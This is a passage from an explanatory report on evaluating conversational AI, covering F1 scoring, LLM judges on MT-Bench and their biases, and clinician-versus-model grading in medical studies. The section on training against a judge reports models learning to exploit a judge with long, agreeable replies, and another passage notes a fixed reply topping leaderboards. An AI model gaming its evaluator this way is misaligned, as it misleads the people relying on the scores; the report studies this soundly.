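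F1 is reproducible only if everyone prepares the text the same way. Many programs remove articles first, which raises "The country is Sweden" from 0.40 to 0.50 and leaves "It is not Sweden" at 0.40. Languages without spaces between words need another rule for splitting text. One common evaluation splits Chinese and Japanese into single characters, so F1 scores in those languages aren't comparable with English ones.

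F1 is strongly but predictably biased towards short answers. Model judges have several biases that are harder to anticipate, and they also make plain mistakes. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user says that their astronomy course still treats Pluto as a planet. A system correctly reports this, but the judge marks it wrong because Pluto is officially a dwarf planet. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues treat judged accuracy as a complement to F1.

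A judge's scores also depend on its prompt. Chen and colleagues warn that a lenient prompt can reverse the ranking of memory systems, and they use a strict one. Wu and colleagues tell the judge to be generous and accept an answer that touches on the same topic as the reference. Replacing F1 with a judge therefore makes scores depend much less on how a system words its answers, but it makes them depend on how researchers word the judge's instructions. Accuracy figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable, even though both teams used LoCoMo.

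### Shortening answers before scoring

Wu and colleagues kept F1 but had a language model cut every answer down to its essential part before scoring it. To show why, they use the question of when Caroline went to a support group, which has the reference answer "7 May 2023". Their program counts punctuation marks as words.

| Reply | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | Yes | 0.38 |
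| 8 May 2023 | No | 0.67 |
| May 7, 2023 | Yes | 0.86 |

Before shortening, the wrong date has a higher F1 score than the correct sentence. Removing punctuation and articles wouldn't fix this, since it would raise the sentence's score only to 0.46.

Shortening the answers also changed the ranking of the memory systems. The next table gives F1 on LoCoMo for the six systems that Wu and colleagues scored both ways, and the share of answers the model judge accepted.

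| Memory system | F1 before shortening | F1 after shortening | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.9 | 42.9 | 78% |
| MemoryOS | 35.7 | 37.4 | 64% |
| MemTree | 35.4 | 38.5 | 67% |
| Mem0 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 63% |
| LightMem | 29.9 | 34.7 | 67% |
| A-MEM | 26.9 | 27.6 | 52% |

The table gives MemTree's overall accuracy as the weighted average of its accuracy on the four types of question. The paper reports 72.9%, which can't be right because it is higher than MemTree's accuracy on any of the four.

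Before the answers were shortened, F1 and the judge ranked three of the 15 pairs of systems differently. Afterwards, they differed on only one pair, MemoryOS and LightMem. Zep's F1 lead over MemoryOS grew from 0.2 points to 5.5, which better fits the large gap in judged accuracy. Zep had apparently been losing points for wordy answers. Across all 12 systems, the Spearman correlation between F1 on the shortened answers and judged accuracy is about 0.95, although one very weak system makes agreement somewhat easier.

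Shortened F1 and the judge still sometimes disagree. MemGPT beat a graph-based version of Mem0 by 2.8 points on shortened F1, but the judge accepted 50% of MemGPT's answers and 59% of the Mem0 version's. Shortening also removes part of F1's appeal, because a language model has to process every answer. That model may drop something important. If an assistant says "probably 7 May, but it could have been the 8th", the model may keep only the first date and turn a hedge into a confident answer. Researchers who shorten answers should check a sample against the originals.

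### Where F1 still works

F1 is most reliable when every system answers in the same brief style and the test accepts several forms of the right answer. A good example is *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether giving a model the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer helps it recall the rest. All 16 models saw five sample answers and an instruction to provide only the exact answer. The study scored each reply against whichever accepted alternative it matched best.

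The main measure was a model judge, which agreed with author-checked labels on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. The hint also raised exact match and F1 for every model. For Llama-3.1 8B, the average gains on three English tests were 15.5 percentage points in judged accuracy, 13.8 in exact match and 18.2 in F1. Absolute scores differed much more between metrics. Without the hint, the judge accepted about 55% of this model's answers, while only 38% were exact matches.

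Part of the increase in F1 came from the hint itself, which was taken from the reference and counted as part of the reply. But exact match, which gives no credit for a correct beginning alone, showed the same improvement. In a setting like this, F1 can show whether a change helped, but a score of 49 out of 100 doesn't mean the model answered 49% of questions correctly.

These conditions rarely hold for a chat assistant in ordinary use, because its answers vary in length and users may want an explanation. A team that reports F1 for such a system should at least use the same answering prompt throughout and publish the average answer length next to the score. If a new version has a lower F1 and longer answers, the team needs to read some of those answers before deciding that the new version is worse. The team can also save effort by accepting exact matches automatically and sending only the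 remaining answers to a judge or a human rater.

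## MT-Bench and the use of language models as judges

Unlike word-overlap metrics, a language model given only written instructions can handle paraphrase and take the conversation into account. It can rate "Heard the film about Turing is out!", the reply that scored 0 on BLEU, as a sensible answer to a friend who has just suggested a movie.

### How a model judge works

The instructions, or judging prompt, contain the conversation, the reply or replies to grade, the criteria and the form of the verdict. A short prompt might read:

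> Here are a customer's question and the answers of two assistants, A and B. Decide which answer would help the customer more. Consider whether each one is correct, relevant and complete. Ignore the order and length of the answers. Give your reasons in two sentences, then write A, B or TIE on the last line.

A program sends this prompt for every question and reads the last line of each verdict. A system's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Alternatively, the judge grades one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10, and evaluators average the grades. With six systems and 80 two-turn questions, this reduces the number of calls from 2,400 (15 pairs of systems on 160 turns) to 960. However, single grades may miss small differences, and they shift more when evaluators change the judge model.

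Evaluators can also give the judge a rubric, with criteria such as "asks for the booking number before changing the flight", and count how many each answer meets. Or they can supply a reference answer, which helps even with questions the judge can answer unaided. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 two wrong totals for a purchase of books, $115 and $295. GPT-4 listed the prices correctly but added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. When asked the question separately, it gave the correct total of $280.

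On ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the ordinary prompt. The number fell to 6 with an instruction to solve the problem first, and to 3 with a prompt that included a solution GPT-4 had written before seeing the answers.

### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, role play, maths and coding. In one question, the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes, at a cost of about a dollar per question. The researchers called these voters experts because they were more skilled than typical crowdworkers. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website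 where users compare two anonymous models.

GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. The table shows how often two judges agreed.

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, second turn | 66% | 85% |
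| GPT-4 and a Chatbot Arena user | 64% | 87% |
| Random choices | 33% | 50% |

The study's best-known result is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. This result comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. On the first turn, that column leaves out 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and experts, including those where GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed. Leaving these out can make a poor judge look good. With ties excluded, an early Claude model agreed with Chatbot Arena users 84% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4. But that figure covers only 48% of the sampled votes, compared with 63% for GPT-4. With ties included, the Claude model's agreement was 53%.

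The comparison with human agreement also favours GPT-4. If three experts vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, whereas a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three experts. Zheng and colleagues point this out and suggest using a stricter standard, how often individual experts agreed with the majority. On the first turn, this was 90% with ties excluded, not far above GPT-4's 85%, and 81% with ties included, well above GPT-4's 66%.

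Whenever an expert disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, the researchers showed the expert its explanation. The experts found the explanation reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. The explanations may have included things the experts had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong verdict.

GPT-4's grades showed differences between models that an older kind of test missed. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 47.0 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Alpaca-13B, a version that was, scored 48.1. GPT-4 gave their MT-Bench answers average grades of 2.6 and 4.5 out of 10.

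### Easy pairs

The six models in the study varied widely in quality, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. When two models had similar win rates, GPT-4 and the experts agreed on about 70% of the votes that weren't ties. When one model was far better, they agreed on nearly all of them.

A judge's overall agreement with people therefore depends on the mix of easy and close pairs. Suppose it agrees with people on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones. If 60% of the test pairs are easy, its overall agreement is 81%. But a team choosing between two versions of its own chatbot has mostly close pairs, and on those the judge's 60% agreement is not much better than tossing a coin.

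Like accuracy, raw agreement is misleading when faults are rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model judge checked whether 105 responses from recent models contained faithful descriptions. It called every response faithful, so it matched the human labels on 102 of them but missed all three inaccurate ones, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on the MT-Bench votes and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. The table shows six of the judges. Position bias here is the difference between 50% and the win rate of answers in one position, so 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time.

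| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, ties excluded | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 82.5% | 0.44 | 80.4% | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.004 |
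| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.038 |

Chance agreement explains only part of the large gap between the percentages and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and kappa appears to include.

Over two years, language model judges became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their agreement with the MT-Bench votes barely changed. This is probably because the experts who voted agreed with each other only 81% of the time. Even a perfect judge could not score much higher than the best ones do now, so MT-Bench is no longer a good way to choose between strong judges.

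### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. The early Claude model was consistent in only 24% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75%.

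This was a hard test, since two answers from the same model are often about equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 99% of the time. Position bias is therefore most harmful in close comparisons, which developers care about most.

The standard correction for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match. This doubles the cost, but a judge that always picks the first answer then produces ties instead of false wins. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three sample judgements to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much and agreement with the experts hardly changed.

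Many newer judges have less position bias, though low bias on one test doesn't guarantee low bias on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none on MT-Bench, but its bias was among the most visible in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models chose between a sound research design and one with a planted flaw. When it picked the sound design in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. It had apparently recognised the flaw and still chose the flawed design when the order changed.

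Judges can also favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the one shown first both times in only one.

### Length bias

Judges may also prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each one by putting a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model preferred the padded answers 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

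The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length did not exceed 0.011 for any of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. This suggests that bias toward longer answers has shrunk considerably since 2023. A test that pads answers without adding information would be stronger evidence, because a correlation can't separate a bias toward length from a preference for the useful detail that longer answers often contain.

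Evaluators can correct for length statistically. They fit a model that predicts the judge's verdicts from the two systems and the difference in length between their answers, then use it to estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied this to an automatic leaderboard, which raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that one fixed reply, given to every question, could still top automatic leaderboards, including one that corrected for length.

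### Self-preference

A judge may overrate answers that it wrote itself. Zheng and colleagues compared models' win rates under model judges with their win rates under human judges. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people did, and Claude's was 25% higher. But both judges also overrated some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion. Self-preference is hard to isolate because a model's answers also differ from others in style and quality.

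Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by having models judge selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. But they raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

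Hiding authors' names is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, but it may not be enough for written answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and a model's own text is familiar to it even without a name.

In recent tests with clear criteria, language models seem to favour their own answers only slightly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol grade factual answers from four models, including itself, and compared its grades with those of three graduate annotators. The model gave full marks too often to all four, by 2.0 percentage points for its own answers and by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the others.

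### Panels of judges

Another correction is to average the verdicts of several models from different companies. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) introduced such panels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, summarise that paper's finding that a panel of smaller models correlated better with human judgements than a single judge did, favoured its members' own answers less and cost substantially less.

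Averaging judges' scores helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the three models had a Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa, of 0.41, while three human annotators had 0.09. Yet each model's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. Adding similar judges would have made the panel's scores steadier without bringing them much closer to the annotators' scores. However, the annotators agreed so little on exact scores that their average is a poor standard.

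### What the newest judges do well

Model judges agree most closely with people when the criteria leave little room for opinion. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked whether an agent had met the items in a rubric and agreed with human judgements on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. GPT-5.6 Sol's kappa with the graduate annotators on factual answers was between 0.82 and 0.88. Many teams would accept this level of agreement between two people.

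Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten recent models to mark a response to each of 600 difficult questions as correct or incorrect, given a verified answer. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the judges' consensus as the correct label for 553 questions and resolved only 47 by hand. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges therefore counted as a correct verdict.

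The judges differed in what share of their remaining errors were wrongly accepted answers. Switching models changed this share by up to 56 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt reduced it by 29. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore give a chatbot different scores. For this reason, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) chose GPT-5.4 (kappa 0.715), whose false acceptances and false rejections were more balanced, over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa (0.726). GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items, compared with 67.7% for the majority of experts.

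Results are more uneven for whole conversations. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with trained annotators on 242 customer-service conversations. For telecom customers, the average human and model scores for turn efficiency were within about 20% of each other. But the models' average scores were about twice the annotators' for user experience, and a sixth to a third of the annotators' on two safety measures. Because these are averages, even the close match on efficiency doesn't show that people and models agreed about individual conversations.

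The same study shows why companies still want to use language models as judges. A person needed 24 to 36 minutes for each case and could finish 10 to 15 in a working day. At April 2026 list prices, Claude Opus 4.6 could read a 2,000-token conversation at a cost of about one cent.

### Repeatable scores that don't match human ratings

Teams sometimes test a judge by running it several times on the same answers, but repeatable scores can still be invalid. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst position bias, even though both had a repeat reliability of at least 0.95.

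In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model used a written rubric to score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%, but their Pearson correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's almost 10.

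Controlling for length changed the correlations only to 0.27 and 0.36, so length did not explain the disagreement. The type of question mattered much more, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 on factual questions and 0.08 and 0.13 on reasoning questions.

All the answers in the study came from a very weak model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the judges might do better or worse on the output of a modern chatbot. The nine raters also agreed more closely than those in most studies of open-ended text, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of individuals, so the judges' failure might look less stark against a more typical panel.

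Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google now recommends testing LLM judges for stability, by repeating runs, and for validity, by comparing them with human experts and correcting for chance agreement. Google also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

### Judging whether a conversation went well

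Most tests of LLM judges compare them with people who read the answers afterwards. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) instead compared them with the participants' own reports. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, most about half an hour long. After each one, the speakers answered survey questions about how much they enjoyed it and how well it had gone. Four models rated each conversation from 0 to 10, using the transcript or, for three of them, the audio.

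The highest Spearman correlation with the speakers' reports was 0.32. The judges' measured accuracy depended heavily on which conversations the researchers paired. When one conversation came from the 91 most successful and the other from the 35 least successful, one judge, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored the more successful one higher 94% of the time. On a broader sample of pairs, the same judge was right 66% of the time. Choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time on the first set of pairs and 61% on the broader sample.

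Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because speakers can enjoy or dislike a conversation without showing it. The study did not test how well human listeners could guess the speakers' reports, but it included a human benchmark for another set of recordings, 200 phone calls in which people booked or changed flights with AI agents or a human agent. Raters compared the calls in pairs, and an individual rater agreed with the others 84% of the time about which agent had handled the task better. Choosing the shorter call was right 65% of the time, and none of the judges did better. The judges were open models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer, so the strongest commercial models might have done better.

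Having judges compare two conversations directly did not solve the problem, because two of the judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. The researchers also propose having each new judge rate the same 32 conversations, then rescaling its scores to match the average and spread of the human scores. This makes scores from different judges comparable, but it doesn't change how each judge ranks the conversations or correct its mistakes.

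### Training against a judge

As with ADEM, a system trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) observed this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict the next line in everyday conversations from DailyDialog.

They first compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 50 replies. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, correlated with people at only 0.34 on intent and 0.35 on style, even after extensive work on the prompt. With so few replies, the true correlation for intent could be from about 0.07 to 0.56. The correlation was above 0.5 on whether a reply had the same meaning as the real one and whether it included all its information, so the researchers used only those two criteria for training. Claude was too expensive to run throughout, so they used another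 copy of Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, after checking that its scores on the two criteria correlated with Claude's at above 0.5.

The judge's scores rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that replied directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with what the human speaker had said, without knowing which was which. Before training, the model had a win rate of 36.5%. After training with the judge, neither version won any comparisons. A model trained directly on the human replies, without a judge, had a win rate of 47.25%.

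The judge-trained models had learned to write long, excessively agreeable replies. They also asked needless questions, repeated recent lines word for word and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models developed other ways to exploit the judge. All of these worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but no model was trained against Claude, so the results don't show whether one would have learned to exploit different weaknesses.

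## Clinicians and model judges rating the same medical answers in Rwanda

A health service that runs a chatbot needs someone to check its answers for as long as people use it. Clinicians cost more than the graduate students who voted on MT-Bench answers at about a dollar per question. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges could do this work in Rwanda.

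### The answers and the raters

The material came from an earlier project, which Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Community health workers, who provide basic care with limited training, recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Five language models and local clinicians answered them, and the team translated the material so that every question was available in both Kinyarwanda and English.

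Six general practitioners from a district hospital then rated the answers to 524 of the questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions, irrelevant content, likelihood of harm, understanding of local conditions and demographic bias. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met with a supervisor to discuss any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the clinicians could not resolve their disagreements. They kept no record of the scores before discussion, so nobody knows how much the clinicians disagreed at first.

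Five model judges scored the same answers: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS (an open model from OpenAI) and MedGemma (a medical model from Google). Their prompt contained the same rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length.

According to Williams and colleagues, clinicians earned $9.17 for each response they rated. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about $0.12 per response, or one seventy-fifth as much. The difference may be smaller, because Rutunda and colleagues give $9.17 as the fee for a "question–answer pair", a term they also use for a question with all six of its answers. If the fee covered six answers, each clinician rating cost about $1.53, or about 13 times as much as Claude's.

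Rutunda and colleagues estimate that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 or so community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee. At Claude's price, the same checks would cost about $1.7 million.

### What counted as a match

Williams and colleagues estimated the clinicians' and the judge's average scores on each criterion. The judge counted as equivalent if there was at least a 95% probability that its average was within 0.2 points of the clinicians', even if their scores on individual answers differed. If clinicians averaged 4.3 on clear communication, for example, an equivalent judge had to average between 4.1 and 4.5. A judge whose average was almost certainly above that range counted as lenient, and one whose average was almost certainly below it counted as harsh. Otherwise the result was inconclusive.

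Claude's ratings were equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma's on three, Gemini's on one and GPT-OSS's on none. For GPT-5, the paper reports equivalence on two criteria in the results but only one in the discussion. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on eight.

The researchers also combined the judges into panels. A panel that weighted all five equally was equivalent to the clinicians on only one of the eleven criteria. A panel weighted 45% Claude, 38% Gemini and 16% MedGemma was equivalent on five. But the researchers had chosen those weights to bring the panel as close as possible to the clinicians on the same criteria, so it might do worse on new answers.

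Because the test compares averages, a judge can pass it while giving high scores to the wrong answers. Agreement on individual answers was low. The mean weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.53 between pairs of models, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. The models therefore agreed more with each other than with the clinicians, which limits what a panel of models can achieve.

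A kappa of 0.32 looks low for clinicians who had settled all their larger differences. One likely reason is that many answers scored close to 5, so one-point differences made up much of the variation. *DischargeBench* (2026) had a similar problem when testing chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions. Physicians and a model judge rated most conversations 4 or 5, so they agreed on the general level of quality but could not reliably rank the conversations.

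The comparison between models and clinicians also depends on the statistic. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated for each group as a whole, was slightly higher for the clinicians (0.55) than for the models (0.50), apparently because a few models, such as Gemini, rated the answers differently from the rest.

Language affected some judges more than others. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's average scores moved 0.24 points further from the clinicians' and GPT-5's moved 0.12 points further. Claude's moved only 0.05 points, and GPT-OSS's came 0.13 points closer.

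### A fault the judges never found

One criterion asked how well an answer avoided bias based on age, gender, race, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. Nearly every model judge gave every answer full marks, so those judges' scores could not be used to find biased answers. The clinicians did see bias in some answers, and no judge or panel was equivalent to them on this criterion. The study can't show which answers were actually biased.

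If the clinicians found bias in only a few answers, raw agreement would look high even if the model judges missed all of them, as accuracy did for the support assistant that never handed a customer over to a human agent. *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions and averaged 96.6% accuracy on bias. The labels were heavily skewed, so the accuracy doesn't show whether the judges found any of the biased answers.

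The equivalence test can also miss a rare fault. If clinicians gave 4% of answers a 1 for bias and the rest a 5, their average would be 4.84, and a judge that always gave 5 would count as equivalent. The Rwandan clinicians evidently marked down enough answers for the difference to show.

### Biases on both sides

The table shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose for longer answers (per standard deviation of length) and for answers from the rater's own family. "Own family" means models from the same family for a model judge, and people for clinicians. A factor of 1 means no bias.

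| Rater | Longer answers | Own family's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 1.66 |

Claude has no second figure because no Claude model wrote any of the answers. Its ratings were the closest to the clinicians' overall, but it had the second-strongest preference for length, despite being instructed to ignore it. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content but showed no such pattern for omissions.

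The clinicians' 2.65 presumably means that they rated human answers more generously than the model judges did, or than the answers' length and other features would predict. It doesn't mean that they gave human answers higher scores overall. In the same ratings, Rutunda and colleagues found that every model outscored the local clinicians, with Gemini 2 ahead of the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Some of the clinicians' generosity may be good judgement, if a colleague's brief answer was more practical than the model judges' scores suggested.

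Model judges may also undervalue human writing. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models with experts at a German hospital. For discharge summaries, the experts preferred the human-written version in 84.6% of comparisons, while GPT-OSS preferred it in 66.3%.

### HealthBench and its yes-or-no criteria

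Other medical studies have found closer agreement. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubric may explain the difference, because HealthBench's rubric questions are narrower.

A HealthBench case is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and physicians have written criteria for the reply. Each criterion has a number of points, which is negative for errors and dangerous advice. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the sum of the points for met criteria divided by the total positive points available. For example, if a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed a button battery, the criteria might be "says to go to an emergency department now" (+10), "asks when it happened" (+5) and "recommends making the child vomit" (−9). A reply that meets the first and third scores (10 − 9) / 15,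 or 0.07.

OpenAI's test of the grader used 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, rather than criteria written for a single one. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the physicians' 60,896 verdicts from that test. In 77% of them, the physician judged the criterion to be met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

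OpenAI therefore used macro F1, a measure that such a grader couldn't do well on. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, also uses macro F1 because the measure gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The grader that always answers "met" gets an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44. One that marks a random 77% as met gets about 0.50. GPT-4.1 got 0.709, which is clearly better than guessing but leaves many disagreements.

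OpenAI considered this good enough because GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both cases. In Rwanda, a model judge instead had to reproduce the clinicians' average score. The model judges there would, on average, also have failed OpenAI's standard, because they agreed with the clinicians less than the clinicians agreed with each other. But those clinicians had discussed their scores first, which made their agreement harder to match.

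Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, even though the criteria were yes-or-no. Most of the splits depended on the particular case, and few came from some physicians being stricter than others or some criteria being more contentious. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. When Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts about case-specific criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

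Newer judges don't seem to have closed the gap. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a sample of the HealthBench verdicts. The models' majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.68 with one prompt and 0.62 with OpenAI's grading prompt. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.709, because Han and Kim left out cases where the physicians were tied, and three of the five judges were small models.

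A model judge can misapply even a yes-or-no criterion. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a trial run, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting only of questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

### A judge for questions about surgery

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement with physicians. The study, conducted at the Mayo Clinic, evaluated an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery, using 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians put each exchange into one of four categories and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. Gemini 2.5 Flash categorized the same exchanges and chose the physicians' category 93.1% of the time, with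 a kappa of 0.85.

| Physicians' category | Exchanges | Judge chose the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant question, good answer | 884 | 94% |
| Relevant question, bad or missing answer | 324 | 91% |
| Off-topic message, handled properly | 44 | 95% |
| Off-topic message, answered when it shouldn't have been | 33 | 85% |

Faults were common here, unlike demographic bias in Rwanda. Physicians judged 357 responses to be wrong, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them only 72% of the time. The actual judge caught 322 of the 357. It also rejected 50 responses that the physicians had accepted, half of them because the answer was incomplete or not specific enough. It estimated the assistant's overall accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%.

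This judge had much more help than the model judges in Rwanda. Its prompt turned the physicians' rules into a sequence of decisions, with worked examples and instructions for borderline cases, and the team had refined the prompt on 132 practice questions. The judge also received passages from the clinic's approved guidance, while the judges in Rwanda had only whatever their training had covered about local medicine.

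The assistant being judged also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge may get the same things wrong, which could explain why it approved some of the 35 bad responses. But the judge rejected slightly more responses than the physicians did, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own model in general.

### Labels for conversational acts

The test in *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) is even narrower. It checks whether a chatbot makes the right kind of move in a conversation. If a user says "Got it" after an explanation, the chatbot should acknowledge this and not explain further. If the user says "What did you say?", it should repeat itself. The judge, Mistral Large, only labels the reply, for example as an answer, a repetition or a paraphrase. Fixed rules then determine which labels pass.

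A human annotator labelled 60 replies independently. The annotator and the judge chose the same label for 78.3% of them (kappa 0.75) and agreed on whether the reply passed for 95% (kappa 0.90). Most of their disagreements over labels therefore didn't change the result. For example, if one rater calls "You're welcome" an acknowledgement and the other calls it a response to thanks, the reply passes either way, so merging such labels is sensible. But with one annotator and 60 replies, the exact kappa values are uncertain.

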